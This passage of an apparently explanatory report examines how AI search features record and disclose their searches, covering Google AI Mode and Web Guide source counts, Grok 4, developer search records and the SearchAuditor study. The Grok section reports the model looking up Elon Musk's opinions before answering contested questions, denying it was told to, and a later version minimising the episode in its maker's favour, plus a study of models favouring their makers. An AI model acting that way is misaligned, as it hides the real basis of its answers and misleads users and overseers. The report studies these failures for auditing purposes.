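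The July captures contained no sub-queries either; the only search query in each was the one the user had typed. RESONEO found the word "fanout" in the code, but it was the name of a visual animation. Fan-out happens on Google's servers, so these captures can't show how many sub-queries ran, or whether any did. RESONEO advises readers to treat sub-query counts as Google's own account.

### Counting the pages in Web Guide

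Web Guide reveals more. When RESONEO searched for "what is a sd card", the page displayed "Deeply analyzed 21 results, 12 selected". The data behind the page also included a number and a summary for each of the 21 documents, and the generated text referred to them by number.

The highest document number implied a list of at least 45 candidates, 24 of which were missing from the data. RESONEO reasonably infers that Google found those 24 pages and discarded them before the model read them. Google may have discarded more, because candidates dropped after the last numbered document would leave no gap in the numbering.

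Of the 21 documents that Google said it had analysed, 12 appeared as cards, which are the boxes with a link that users can see. The generated text cited 14, including 6 that had no card. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | With a card | Without a card | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited in the text | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Not cited | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 12 | 9 | 21 |

The text cited six documents that had no card. According to RESONEO, such documents have no visible link, so the references to them exist only in the data behind the page. Two of the 21 documents were YouTube pages. Neither had a card, but the text cited them six times in total, so a user who judged the sources by the cards would not know that YouTube was among them. The table also lists four pages that users could see but that the text never cited.

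RESONEO describes the six as sources that contributed to the answer without being credited. But a reference number, like any other citation, doesn't prove that the document influenced the text.

Other captures were larger. Web Guide read between 141 and 166 documents for these and displayed between 69 and 80. RESONEO gives "50 to 60%" as the share displayed in one place and as the share hidden in another, so it is safer to calculate from the counts:

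```
smallest counts:  (141 − 69) / 141 ≈ 51% hidden
largest counts:   (166 − 80) / 166 ≈ 52% hidden
```

The search with the fewest sources read may not be the one with the fewest displayed. Even with the most extreme pairings, the hidden share would be between 43% and 58%, or about half. These searches used a web address that forces Web Guide to appear. RESONEO found that this makes the list of candidates two to four times as long as usual, so ordinary users of the experiment would probably see smaller numbers.

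The Web Guide counts are weak evidence of what AI Mode read for a particular question, though the two features may search in a similar way. RESONEO found that both fetch their data from the same address on Google's servers and use the same kinds of session codes, and it concludes that they share a retrieval system. But only a third to a half of the pages that AI Mode cited were among those Web Guide had read for the same query. Eighteen pages had a number in both features, and none had the same number in both.

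The displayed sources also vary between features. For the SD card query, the ordinary results included 16 websites, the AI Overview 12, AI Mode 11 and Web Guide 18. Only five websites appeared in all four. Google has said that AI Overviews and AI Mode may use different models and techniques, so their links will differ.

### FastSearch: the testimony and the guesses

Some details of Google's retrieval became public in 2025, during the federal remedies trial in the US Department of Justice's antitrust case against the company. Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, testified about an internal system called FastSearch. Judge Mehta wrote, in an opinion quoted by RESONEO, that FastSearch produces short ranked lists of web results that a model can use to write an answer. It is faster than ordinary Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are lower in quality than Search's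 fully ranked results. FastSearch relies on RankEmbed, a ranking model trained on records of people's searches and clicks and on scores from human raters.

The testimony concerned how Google's Gemini models use search results in general and did not establish that AI Mode uses FastSearch. That idea comes largely from DEJAN, another search-marketing agency, which suggested it in May 2025 based on experiments. PPC Land notes that Google has not confirmed it, although the timeline in the site's earlier article on Fox states that researchers and antitrust filings "reveal" the connection. For Web Guide, the evidence is a report by Pete Meyers of the marketing software company Moz. RESONEO treats that report with caution because it is a secondary source.

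There are also reasons to doubt the idea. Google says that its AI features use its core ranking systems. Todorovic called the retrieval and ranking behind AI Overviews "the old style, the old school", and said that AI Mode also runs on Search but has new infrastructure. These statements don't mention FastSearch and are too general to rule it out. RESONEO also raises the possibility that Google reserves its better retrieval for its own products and offers FastSearch to outside developers.

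An auditor would want to know which of these is true, because if AI Mode uses FastSearch, an auditor who managed to obtain a sub-query and typed it into Google would get a better list of pages than the model did. The auditor might then fault the model for not using a good source that it never received.

### Source links in political searches

Researchers can still study what Google displays. Shir Weinbrand, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology, worked at the Australian research centre ADM+S to analyse more than 17,000 Google results pages. They came from desktop and mobile searches in Australia between April and June 2025, covering political issues, elections, politicians and political news. According to the centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026), nearly half of the searches produced an AI Overview, although Google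 had publicly suggested it would limit the feature for hard news.

Searches about political issues tended to produce long summaries with more structure and explanation, but often without prominent links in the text. Searches about political news and procedures often produced simpler summaries. A reader who asked about a contested policy might therefore get a fuller explanation but have more trouble tracing each part to its source.

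Weinbrand's finding concerns links within the text, and a summary without them can still have links elsewhere on the page. The centre's announcement gives no percentage for how often in-text links were missing. The data are from 2025. In May 2026, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced new ways for Google to show links. The study is therefore better evidence that the display of links varied by subject than of how many links users see today.

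For some searches, most often about politicians and sensitive subjects, Google showed only the message "An AI Overview is not available for this search." Users cannot tell from this message whether Google lacked reliable information, had a technical problem or chose not to answer. Weinbrand recommends several changes to the display, including a number beside each citation icon to show how many sources are behind it.

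### Would longer lists help users?

Google told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which was considering new rules for AI search, that "excessive attribution of lots of sources" might make the product worse for users and lead to fewer clicks, according to *Google ordered to put clearer links in AI search*. Google added that publishers might withdraw their content if there were too few links.

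The first point is plausible because few people would read a list of 166 pages under an answer about memory cards, and the most useful links would be hard to find in it. Google also has an interest in a simple page that keeps people using its search engine, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

The CMA partly accepted it. Its June 2026 order requires Google to explain how it selects content for attribution, but the *Publisher CR Notice* lets Google consider the user's experience, the design of the page and the diversity of sources. The CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026) also lists figures that publishers should receive, such as impressions, clicks and click-through rates. From these, a newspaper would learn how often Google showed its link but not which sub-query found its article. Publishers can also remove a whole site from Google's AI search features, but this doesn't let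 them correct how a particular answer used their work.

But Google could keep the visible list short and put the rest behind a button. It already uses expandable groups of links, and Web Guide has displayed as many as 80 pages for one search. Clutter is therefore a good argument against showing everything by default, but a weak one against letting users open a full list.

### Would published sub-queries help spammers?

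Sub-queries raise a different problem, because they could show marketers what to write. In *How AI Search Platforms Expand Queries with Fan-Out*, published by the marketing agency iPullRank, Stoy (2025) writes that readers who understand the fan-out know what content to "support, fix, or build". Some of that content would be useful. The owner of a gardening site might learn that people with weeds also want to avoid chemicals, and write a good guide to controlling weeds without them.

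But a company that sells weedkiller could publish 50 nearly identical pages, each titled with a common sub-query. If the model read several of them, it might treat one company's advice as agreement among independent sources. Google's guide says that making separate pages for fan-out queries, mainly to manipulate rankings or AI answers, breaks its spam policy.

The guide does not give this as Google's reason for keeping the sub-queries private. It calls such pages an ineffective long-term strategy, since having many pages doesn't make a site better. If that is right, publishing the sub-queries would do limited damage, though the tactic could still work for a few months, and Google would have to find and remove the pages in the meantime.

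Secrecy also offers limited protection against marketers. Developers who use Gemini with Google Search already receive search queries along with the answers. These queries may differ from the ones AI Mode would write, but marketers can start from them. Marketers can also ask any chatbot to guess related searches, and some guesses will be close.

Google has a much weaker case for keeping the counts secret, because spammers can't use them to tailor pages. Web Guide already shows counts, as in "Deeply analyzed 21 results, 12 selected". Google could show the same counts in AI Overviews and AI Mode, along with the number of sub-queries. Users would then know whether an answer came from 5 pages or 150, although the woman in Glasgow still wouldn't have known that all the searches were about England.

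She would need the text of the sub-queries for that. Google could show them only to the person who asked the question, but marketers could use software to run thousands of searches and collect the sub-queries. Researchers with confidential access could study them without publishing a list for spammers to use. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch has tried to get data through European law, which gives some researchers the right to request it.

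## Grok 4: searches for its owner's opinions

In July 2025, users of xAI's new model, Grok 4, could click on its "thoughts" beside an answer and read what it had searched for, whereas Google keeps AI Mode's sub-queries on its servers. Some Grok 4 users found that the model had looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, xAI's owner, before answering questions that did not mention him.

### The searches behind a one-word answer

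xAI released Grok 4 late on Wednesday, July 9. The next day Jeremy Howard, an Australian entrepreneur and researcher, posted a video in which he asked it for a one-word answer about whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. A caption reading "Considering Elon Musk's views" appeared while the model worked, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers find Grok 4 checking Elon Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions*. Grok went through 29 of Musk's posts on the social network X, along with 35 web pages, and answered "Israel".

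Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes paying for an account and getting the same behaviour on the first attempt. The prompt was "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." Grok ran two searches:

```
web:  Elon Musk stance on Israel Palestine conflict
X:    from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)
```

The term "from:elonmusk" limits the results to Musk's account, and "OR" means a post needs to contain only one of the four words. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok again answered "Israel". Someone who saw only the answer would have had no reason to suspect that Grok had searched Musk's posts.

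Willison admitted this was a trick question, but Grok also searched for Musk's views on more ordinary ones. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok did this when asked about abortion, the First Amendment and immigration, but not when asked for the best type of mango.

eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* reports the news agency AFP's own tests. Grok did not cite Musk in most of them. But when asked "Should we colonize Mars?", it looked at Musk's latest posts and gave his opinion as its main response. When asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, it studied polls and then found that Musk's latest posts did not mention the election. It still warned that one candidate's plan for a $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision".

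### Same question, different searches

Grok did not always search for Musk's views, even when asked about Israel and Palestine. When the X user @wasted_alpha asked that question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead.

| User | Whose opinion Grok looked for | Results | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard | Musk's | 29 posts, 35 web pages | "Israel" |
| Willison | Musk's | 19 posts, 10 web pages | "Israel" |
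| @wasted_alpha | Its own | 40 web pages | "Palestine" |

Three runs are too few to show that Musk's posts produced the answer "Israel". Even if the searches had made no difference, there was a one-in-three chance that the one different answer would come from the run without his posts. A proper test would need many more runs, some without the posts in the context.

Grok also behaved differently when Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support". It ran three web searches and two on X, then ignored the one-word limit and wrote a long answer with a table of arguments for each side. Willison suggested that Grok had an odd sense of identity, so when asked for its own opinion, it looked for earlier opinions from itself or its owner.

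### An instruction or an inference?

It was natural to suspect that xAI had told Grok to consult Musk's opinions, because Grok's system prompt had mentioned him before. In February 2025, users found an instruction in the prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", as Fortune (2025) reported. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's chief engineer, blamed a new employee and said that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out.

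Willison looked for a similar line in Grok 4 by asking the model for its system prompt, then posted the result on GitHub (simonw, 2025). For controversial questions that need a search, the prompt includes instructions to find sources that represent all sides and to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Neither the prompt nor the search tool's instructions, which Willison requested separately, mention Musk.

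Willison's best guess was that the model had made the connection to Musk itself. The prompt begins "You are Grok 4 built by xAI", and the model had learned in training that Musk owned xAI. Neither the user's message nor the system prompt that Willison obtained contained Musk's name, and nothing in the history or memory supplied it, so it must have come from the weights of the model that wrote the query.

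That argument only works if Willison's copy of the prompt was complete. A commenter on GitHub pointed out that it lacked the tool specifications, and a model can leave things out when it repeats its prompt. xAI's public collection of prompts wasn't a reliable check either. That same week, xAI blamed antisemitic posts by Grok on instructions that included a line about not being afraid to offend people, and Willison noted that this line was missing from the published prompts. With Grok 4 Heavy, a version that cost $300 a month, Willison could not tell whether the model was withholding its prompt or the app was failing to display it.

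Even a complete prompt would not rule out training as the cause. xAI could have rewarded answers that agreed with Musk, or unintentionally used training text that favoured his views. Tim Kellogg, an AI architect at a software company, told the Associated Press that the behaviour "seems baked into the core of Grok", according to Fast Company Middle East's *Elon Musk’s chatbot Grok searches for his views before answering questions*. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist, thought the model took "you" to mean xAI's leadership, according to the same agency's report in The Journal, *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*. Kellogg and Ringer could both be right, since training may have taught the model to read "you" that way.

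Grok's displayed reasoning offers some support for Willison's guess. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes one user's run, in which Grok wrote, "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered." But in Willison's run, the reason Grok gave was that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence", which would justify looking up any famous commentator. A model's written reasons may also differ from what caused the search.

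AFP's question about Mars doesn't quite fit the guess, because AFP asked what "we" should do, not for Grok's opinion. But Musk is so closely associated with Mars that a model might look him up anyway. When AFP asked Grok whether it had instructions to consult Musk, Grok denied that this was "a default or mandated step". That is consistent with the prompt Willison saw, but a model's account of the behavior it learned in training can't be relied on.

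### xAI's correction

By July 13, xAI had added a comment to the system prompt. According to The Decoder, xAI acknowledged there that forming preferences from the public statements of Grok's developers was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", and said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

xAI gave its explanation two days later, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. When someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion. Knowing that xAI had built it, it then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could "align itself with the company". The statement also covered a second fault. When people asked Grok for its surname, it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler".

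xAI's explanation is very close to Willison's guess. It deserves more weight than an outsider's because xAI could see the full prompt and the training, but xAI also had an interest in saying that nobody had told Grok to search for Musk's views. For the antisemitic posts, xAI said that it had run experiments to find the lines responsible. In its statement about Musk, it described no such experiment, although it could have run a simple one by deleting "built by xAI" from the prompt, asking the same questions again and counting the searches for Musk.

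xAI added two instructions, in separate files:

- Responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.
- If a question concerns Grok's own identity, behaviour or preferences, the model should trust what it already knows and avoid searching. xAI later added "even when asked".

*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) reproduces a Grok 4 prompt from xAI's public collection that contains the second instruction but not the first. Someone who read only that file would not have learned that xAI had also told Grok to disregard Musk's stated beliefs.

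Neither instruction changes the model's weights. If training had given Grok a preference for Musk's views, it could follow the second instruction and still express that preference, without a search that users could notice.

### Did the searches stop?

The Decoder's headline said that Grok 4 was no longer searching for Musk's views, but the article relied on xAI's statement and reported no new test. A later system prompt suggests that xAI was still concerned about the problem in 2026. The prompt, written for Grok 4.2 and dated February 17, 2026, appears in elifuzz (2026), an unofficial archive. It tells the model not to search for or rely on beliefs from Musk, xAI or past Grok responses when asked for a personal opinion on a "politically contentious topic that does not require search".

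If the copy is accurate, xAI kept the rule for seven months after promising to fix the model, perhaps as a precaution or because the fix hadn't fully worked. The rule also might not apply to questions about elections, because they require a search, as AFP's question about the mayor did.

Outsiders could check by asking Grok contested questions and reading its searches, but they would need a lot of runs. Suppose Grok still looked up Musk in 3% of them:

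```
chance of seeing no such search in 10 runs:   0.97¹⁰  ≈ 74%
chance of seeing no such search in 100 runs:  0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%
```

A user who tried ten questions and found nothing would therefore learn very little. The calculation also assumes that each run is independent and the testers choose the kinds of question that trigger the behaviour.

### A fault that outsiders could find

xAI published its explanation six days after the launch, and the visible queries had a lot to do with that. Howard and Willison did not need access to xAI's systems or a large experiment. Willison could also share a link to the conversation, so that anyone could open the reasoning and see the full list of pages and posts. "You can watch it literally do a search on X", Willison told the Associated Press.

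Users who noticed the fault could reword the question, but they couldn't remove Musk's posts from the search results and have Grok answer from the rest. Removing them might not have been enough. When asked about the mayoral election, Grok found no posts by Musk on it but still judged the candidate by his supposed views.

xAI's updates also changed Grok's answers in ways that users could not have seen by reading its searches. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) summarises tests in which The New York Times put questions from a political survey to versions of Grok. By July 11, the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third.

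In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) looked for a related bias. They gave 21 models from seven companies negative news stories about those companies, and had other models score how favourably each model responded. On their scale, 0 means that a company's models treat bad news about it the same as bad news about the other companies, and 1 is the greatest possible favouritism. xAI's models scored highest, at 0.148, followed by DeepSeek's at 0.082. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models also showed some favouritism, while those from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear sign of it.

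One of the stories was a blog post about Grok's searches for Musk. Grok 4.3's answer described the behaviour as a "transient reasoning quirk" that xAI had detected and fixed, and did not credit the users who had reported it first. Finke and Casper chose this answer because it was unusually favourable. Nearly all their prompts included the full text of the story, so a model could favour its maker without searching. They could not tell whether the companies had caused this deliberately or by accident, or whether the models had developed the tendency on their own. Users had been similarly unsure about Grok 4 a year earlier.

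Kröger and Barkett propose a way to detect hidden changes from a chatbot's answers alone. An auditor asks the chatbot the same open questions at two times, turns the answers into embeddings and averages each set. The cosine similarity of the two averages shows how far apart the sets are. The auditor then shuffles the answers between the sets many times. If the shuffled sets are almost never as far apart as the real ones, something has probably changed.

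They tried this on Grok 4 with its published system prompt and with a version they had rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The method flagged all 37 comparisons in which the prompts differed and none of the 13 in which they were the same. However, it can also react to even a typo in the prompt, and it needs earlier answers for comparison. Grok 4 was looking up Musk within a day of its release, so an auditor would have had no earlier answers to compare, but would not have needed any to notice the search in the visible query.

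### What Grok shows in 2026

How much users see in 2026 depends on where they use Grok. The donated logs described earlier, which came from exported files, included its search queries. On X, people can ask Grok to check a post, and it replies publicly. *Fact-check?* (2026) found that 30.4% of these replies named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict with no evidence. A person reading such a reply learns much less about the search than Willison could in 2025.

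The search process has also become harder to display in full. In the February 2026 prompt archived by elifuzz, Grok leads a team of agents that have the same tools and send one another messages. Showing only the leader's searches would leave out any that its teammates ran. When Grok opens a web page, another model summarises it first, so a link to the page would not show which parts reached Grok's context.

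The prompt also describes a tool that searches X by meaning and can limit the results to particular accounts. The account names go in a separate field from the query. If the screen showed only the query, a user might see "Israel Palestine conflict" without knowing that the search was limited to Musk's posts.

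## Search records for developers and auditors

Grok's users could read only as much of a search as xAI showed them. Developers who build products on a company's models get a more consistent record, because each answer comes with structured data that their software can save and compare. When a search goes wrong, this data is usually their best evidence of what happened.

### What Claude's search tool returns

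Anthropic's guide for developers, as it stood in late 2026, prints a sample response to a question about when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. It consists of blocks, in the order in which things happened:

1. A sentence in which the model announces that it will search.
2. The search query, "claude shannon birth date", in plain text.
3. The results. Each has an address, a title, the date of the site's last update and a long encrypted string.
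4. The answer, with a citation that gives the page's address, its title and a quotation of up to 150 characters.

The sample also shows that a 150-character quotation can leave part of an answer unconfirmed. The answer gives Shannon's date of birth and birthplace, Petoskey, Michigan. The quotation, from the opening of Wikipedia's article, includes the date and several of Shannon's professions, but it cuts off mid-word and doesn't mention Petoskey. The full article may well name the town, but the developer can't tell from this response whether the model received that text or the town came from its training data.

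The encrypted string holds the missing text, so developers can tell which pages the search supplied but not which words. When a developer sends the string back to continue the conversation, Anthropic's software decrypts it to restore the results in the model's context. Anthropic explains this use but does not say why it encrypts the text.

They can estimate how many words there were, because Anthropic counts search results towards the tokens it bills. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The sample lists 6,039 input tokens for a one-line question with one search, so the search tool and its results presumably account for nearly all of them.

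An auditor can also tell from the response whether a search found nothing or never ran. The response contains an empty list if the search ran but matched nothing, and an error code if the query was too long or the developer had sent too many requests.

Anthropic also has a web fetch tool, which opens a page at a given address and returns readable results. Anthropic's guide shows a result containing an article's full text and the time of retrieval, and a citation can give the exact position of the quoted passage. A developer could use web fetch to open every page that a search returned. But the fetched text might not match what the model read, as with the downloads in the study of donated logs, especially because web fetch sometimes returns a stored copy.

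### A filter written for one question

In the heat-pump case, a short program cut the search results to three passages. Anthropic introduced this step, called dynamic filtering, in February 2026. According to Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, only the program's final output reaches the model's context, whereas basic search puts all the results there.

The program might include these lines:

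```
for page in pages:
    for line in page.splitlines():
        if "£" in line or "apply by" in line:
            print(line)
```

The program keeps only the lines on each page that contain a pound sign or the words "apply by". It would keep the £6,000 grant and the deadline but drop the line about Scotland having its own scheme.

The developer can read the program in the response and might notice that the rule is too narrow, but may not be able to read what the program printed. Anthropic's reference for Ruby programmers lists a type of web search result in which the printed output is encrypted. In that case, the developer can't read the text that went into the program or the text that came out.

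Anthropic reports that filtering improved performance by an average of 11% and cut input tokens by 24%. It tested two models on BrowseComp and on DeepsearchQA, whose questions each have many correct answers. The DeepsearchQA score, F1, falls for both wrong and missing answers.

| Benchmark | Model | Without filtering | With filtering | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 46.6% | 13.3 |
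| BrowseComp | Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 61.6% | 16.3 |
| DeepsearchQA | Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6% | 59.4% | 6.8 |
| DeepsearchQA | Opus 4.6 | 69.8% | 77.3% | 7.5 |

The four gains average 11.0, so the "11%" evidently means percentage points. The average gain is about 25% relative to the scores without filtering. Using fewer tokens did not always reduce cost. When Anthropic weighted tokens by price, Sonnet's cost fell on both benchmarks but Opus's rose, probably because Opus wrote more code.

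These gains are large, but they are net figures. A filter that corrected the answers to 20 questions in every 100 and spoiled the answers to 4 others would appear in the table as a gain of 16. The published averages don't separate the two, so a developer can't use them to work out how often a filter removes the one sentence that mattered. Benchmark questions also tend to state everything the model needs to know, but the woman in Glasgow never mentioned Scotland, so a sentence about Scotland looked irrelevant to the model.

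### Settings that change the search or the record

Developers can turn filtering off by setting "allowed_callers" to "direct". The results then go straight into the context, so an auditor has one fewer step to reconstruct, although the text still arrives encrypted.

Some developers have to turn filtering off for privacy reasons. Filtering runs in a container, a sealed-off computing environment, and Anthropic keeps data from these containers for up to 30 days. According to *Server tools*, Anthropic therefore excludes filtering from its zero data retention arrangement by default. A clinic that wanted Anthropic to keep none of its data would have to use unfiltered search, which puts more irrelevant text in the context.

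Developers can't both restrict a search to certain websites and block others in the same request. A list of allowed sites can exclude useful ones without the developer noticing. Suppose the developer of the heat-pump assistant allows only gov.uk, to keep out advertising. The setting covers every part of gov.uk but excludes the Scottish Government's site, which is at gov.scot. The response would list official pages without showing that the setting had excluded any others, so an auditor would also need the developer's request.

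The same is true of location. A developer can send a city, region or country with the request to localise the results. If the assistant had sent "Glasgow", a query that never mentioned Scotland might still have returned Scottish pages.

A newer setting, "response_inclusion", lets developers remove part of the record. The default includes everything, but if a developer chooses "excluded", the response omits the searches that a filtering program ran, with their queries and results, once the program has finished with them. Anthropic offers this for agents that don't need the raw search content. It doesn't reduce the number of tokens, because Claude reads only the program's output in either case. The developer might still find the queries in the program's code, but would no longer have the list of pages that the search returned.

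### OpenAI's and Google's records

OpenAI's response lists the model's actions, which can include running a search, opening a page or looking for something within a page. An auditor can therefore see whether the model opened the official page about a grant or relied on what the search engine returned.

The optional list of every source consulted can also contain labels such as "oai-weather", which stand for live data feeds rather than web pages an auditor could open. Developers who use OpenAI's older interface, Chat Completions, can't get the full list.

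OpenAI also lets developers restrict a search to stored pages instead of the live web. An auditor repeating a question many times might get steadier results this way, but the test would differ from what the product's users see.

Google's sample response starts with a short summary of the model's reasoning, followed by the query. Each citation gives the positions of the first and last characters of the part of the answer it applies to. The sample doesn't list pages that the search found but the answer didn't cite. In the sample for another format that Google documents, the links go through a Google address and show only the website's name beside them, so a saved record in that format wouldn't directly identify the page.

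The bill gives developers who use Google's newer models one independent check on the number of queries. Google charges for each query separately, at $14 per 1,000 after 5,000 free searches a month, so a question that leads to two searches is billed as two.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search queries | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Pages found but not cited | Yes | On request | Not in the samples |
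| Text that the search passed to the model | Encrypted, apart from short quotations | No field described | Not in the samples |

None of these three is a complete search record by the definition used here, because they all leave out the text. Developers can fill this gap by running the search themselves. Their own software then answers the model's search requests, so it can save every word it sends to the model and can even change the text first. This comes close to an inspectable context, but the developer has to pay for a search engine and maintain the software. People who use the ordinary ChatGPT or Claude app can't do this.

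### Can an auditor find the mistake?

A complete record helps only if someone can find the mistake in it. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that proposed participatory auditing, tested in *SearchAuditor* whether language models can find such mistakes.

Eight models with downloadable weights used the same two tools, one to search and one to visit pages, to try to answer difficult questions from five benchmarks. Of 3,500 runs, 1,674 ended in a wrong answer. Annotators discarded about a quarter of those, for instance because the record was incomplete, the question was flawed or no single error caused the failure, which left 1,243. The record of each remaining run contained every query, every result and the model's written reasoning, and averaged 73 messages and 65,100 tokens.

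For each run, an annotator marked the step where the failure began and chose one of six causes:

| Cause | What the agent did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate mismanagement | Handled the possible answers badly, for example by settling on one too early | 27.2% |
| Search coverage gap | Never looked where the evidence was | 22.8% |
| Constraint neglect | Accepted an answer that broke a condition in the question | 19.1% |
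| Unverified source reliance | Trusted a source without checking it | 16.5% |
| Entity-relation misbinding | Attached a fact to the wrong person, date or thing | 11.3% |
| Unsupported answer | Gave an answer with no evidence, for none of the reasons above | 3.0% |

One question asked for the smallest cube that is the sum of two different positive cubes in two different ways. No such number exists, because Fermat's Last Theorem rules out even one way. The agent answered 1729, which equals both 1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³ but is not a cube. The agent had noted this in its first message but gave the answer anyway, so the annotator labelled the failure "constraint neglect".

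SearchAuditor is a procedure for finding such failures automatically. A model reads the record three times, with different instructions:

- The holistic audit looks for the failure without following any set method.
- The backward constraint audit lists the conditions in the question and finds those that the evidence doesn't support. It then traces each one back to the point where the agent committed itself without checking. For the cube question, it would ask where the agent had shown that 1729 was a cube.
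- The forward timeline audit makes a short plan for answering the question, then goes through the agent's steps in order and stops at the earliest one that set the failure in motion.

The same model then compares the three reports with the record and chooses one step and one cause. It must cite messages that support its choice, and that choice may match only one of the reports. Finally, the model writes instructions for how the agent should have continued.

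The auditor knows that the answer was wrong but doesn't know the right answer, and it can't search the web. Liang and colleagues compared their procedure with four others, here with GPT-5.5 as the auditor:

| Procedure | Exact step | Cause | Step, cause and repair all acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-Once: one reading of the whole record | 38.3% | 52.0% | 26.6% |
| Step-by-Step: stops at the first decisive error | 31.3% | 46.9% | 21.5% |
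| Binary Search: halves the record repeatedly | 39.0% | 46.7% | 24.5% |
| AgentRx: checks the run against rules it derives | 36.9% | 50.9% | 17.7% |
| SearchAuditor | 44.9% | 54.8% | 32.3% |

In the last column, a step close to the marked one also counts as correct if the annotator considered it equally defensible. SearchAuditor scored 24.6% there with Claude Opus 4.8 and 18.9% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even with a full record, the best combination gave a fully acceptable diagnosis and repair for less than a third of the failures.

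Part of the gain comes from giving the three audits different instructions, rather than from reading the record three times. On a sample of 300 runs, three copies of the holistic audit scored 27.3%, while the three different audits scored 31.7%. Replacing the adjudicator with a simple vote lowered the score to 25.3%.

The true accuracy may be somewhat better or worse than these figures. Only one person labelled each record, after another model had suggested where to look, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. Some of the auditor's apparent mistakes may be reasonable alternatives to the labels. But the test may also have been easier than real use, because the annotators had excluded failures whose cause they couldn't find in the record, and the auditor was told that every run had failed. A developer with thousands of answers of unknown quality would have to find the bad ones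 first, and an auditor looking for a mistake might flag a harmless step in a good answer.

### Editing a failed search

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment whose result didn't depend on the annotators' labels. They had the model Kimi-K2.6 answer 335 new questions, and it got 213 wrong. Because the context can be read and edited, they could keep the record of each failure up to the step that the auditor blamed, add the auditor's instructions as a new message and let the model continue from there.

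| What the researchers did | Failures corrected, out of 213 |
|---|---|
| Started again from the original question | 20 |
| Continued, with a general hint to reconsider | 12 |
| Continued, with instructions from All-at-Once | 9 |
| Continued, with instructions from AgentRx | 13 |
| Continued, with instructions from SearchAuditor | 37 |

Continuing with SearchAuditor's instructions worked nearly twice as often as starting over, but the other attempts to continue did worse than starting over. Liang and colleagues suggest that a model that continues still has its earlier mistakes in its context, so poor advice leaves it on the wrong track. The general hint was given at the same step as SearchAuditor's instructions, so finding the right step was not enough.

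The woman in Glasgow has a similar choice. If she writes "I live in Glasgow now" in the same conversation, the pages about England may stay in the context. If she started a new chat, those pages would be gone, but the memory about Leeds would still be there.

### What each missing part would hide

Liang and colleagues did not remove parts of the records to see how much worse the auditors would do. But their causes give some idea of what an auditor would lose:

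| Missing from the record | What the auditor could no longer tell |
|---|---|
| Search queries | Whether the agent never looked for the evidence or the search engine failed to find it |
| Search results | Whether the right answer was among the pages found |
| Text left after filtering | Whether the model overlooked a sentence or never received it |

In 25% of the failures, the right answer appeared word for word in the text the agent had retrieved. An auditor who couldn't see that text might conclude that the agent hadn't searched enough, and the developer might respond by allowing more searches. More searching would probably not have helped. Among the eight agents, those that used their tools more had fewer coverage gaps, but candidate mismanagement and constraint neglect made up more than half of their failures. The agents also made nearly 17 more tool calls, on average, after the decisive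 mistake.

The third row matters for systems like Claude's, where search results pass through a filter before the model reads them. None of the six causes covers a filter that deletes the decisive sentence. An auditor who had the full pages but not the filtered text would probably blame the model for ignoring a sentence it never received.

Text from searches and web pages made up about three quarters of the average record in this study. Anthropic estimates that a page of 10 kilobytes contains about 2,500 tokens, or roughly four characters per token. At that rate, the quotations in Claude's search responses would replace very little of the text:

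```
text from searches and pages:  49,100 tokens × 4  ≈ 196,000 characters
ten quotations from Claude:    10 × 150           =   1,500 characters
```

That is less than 1%. The developer would still have the queries and the list of pages. From these they could notice a search in the wrong country, but they could seldom tell what the model missed.

All the agents in the study wrote out their reasoning, and Liang and colleagues left models with hidden reasoning to future work. The benchmark questions were also self-contained. A user who asks "Ok and is there still money for that?" leaves out the conditions, so an auditor of ordinary conversations would also need the conversation history, the memory and, for deep research in ChatGPT, the rewritten prompt. Even the exact text would show only what the model could have used, and finding out what it did use takes other methods.

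### Copilot's records of who read what

Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other workplace software, keeps records that the customer's administrators can search. According to Microsoft's guide, each entry identifies the employee, the time and the application, and lists the files, emails and other resources that Copilot accessed. For each resource, the entry can include a label that marks sensitive information, and can show whether Copilot read or changed the resource and whether a company policy blocked access. The entry also has fields for the model's name and version.

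In Microsoft's example, the entry for a conversation lists each message's ID and whether it was a prompt or a response, but not the text, so an investigator would have to look for that elsewhere. For web searches, Microsoft tells administrators to check the entry for the value "BingWebSearch". The guide describes no field for the search query or the web pages found.

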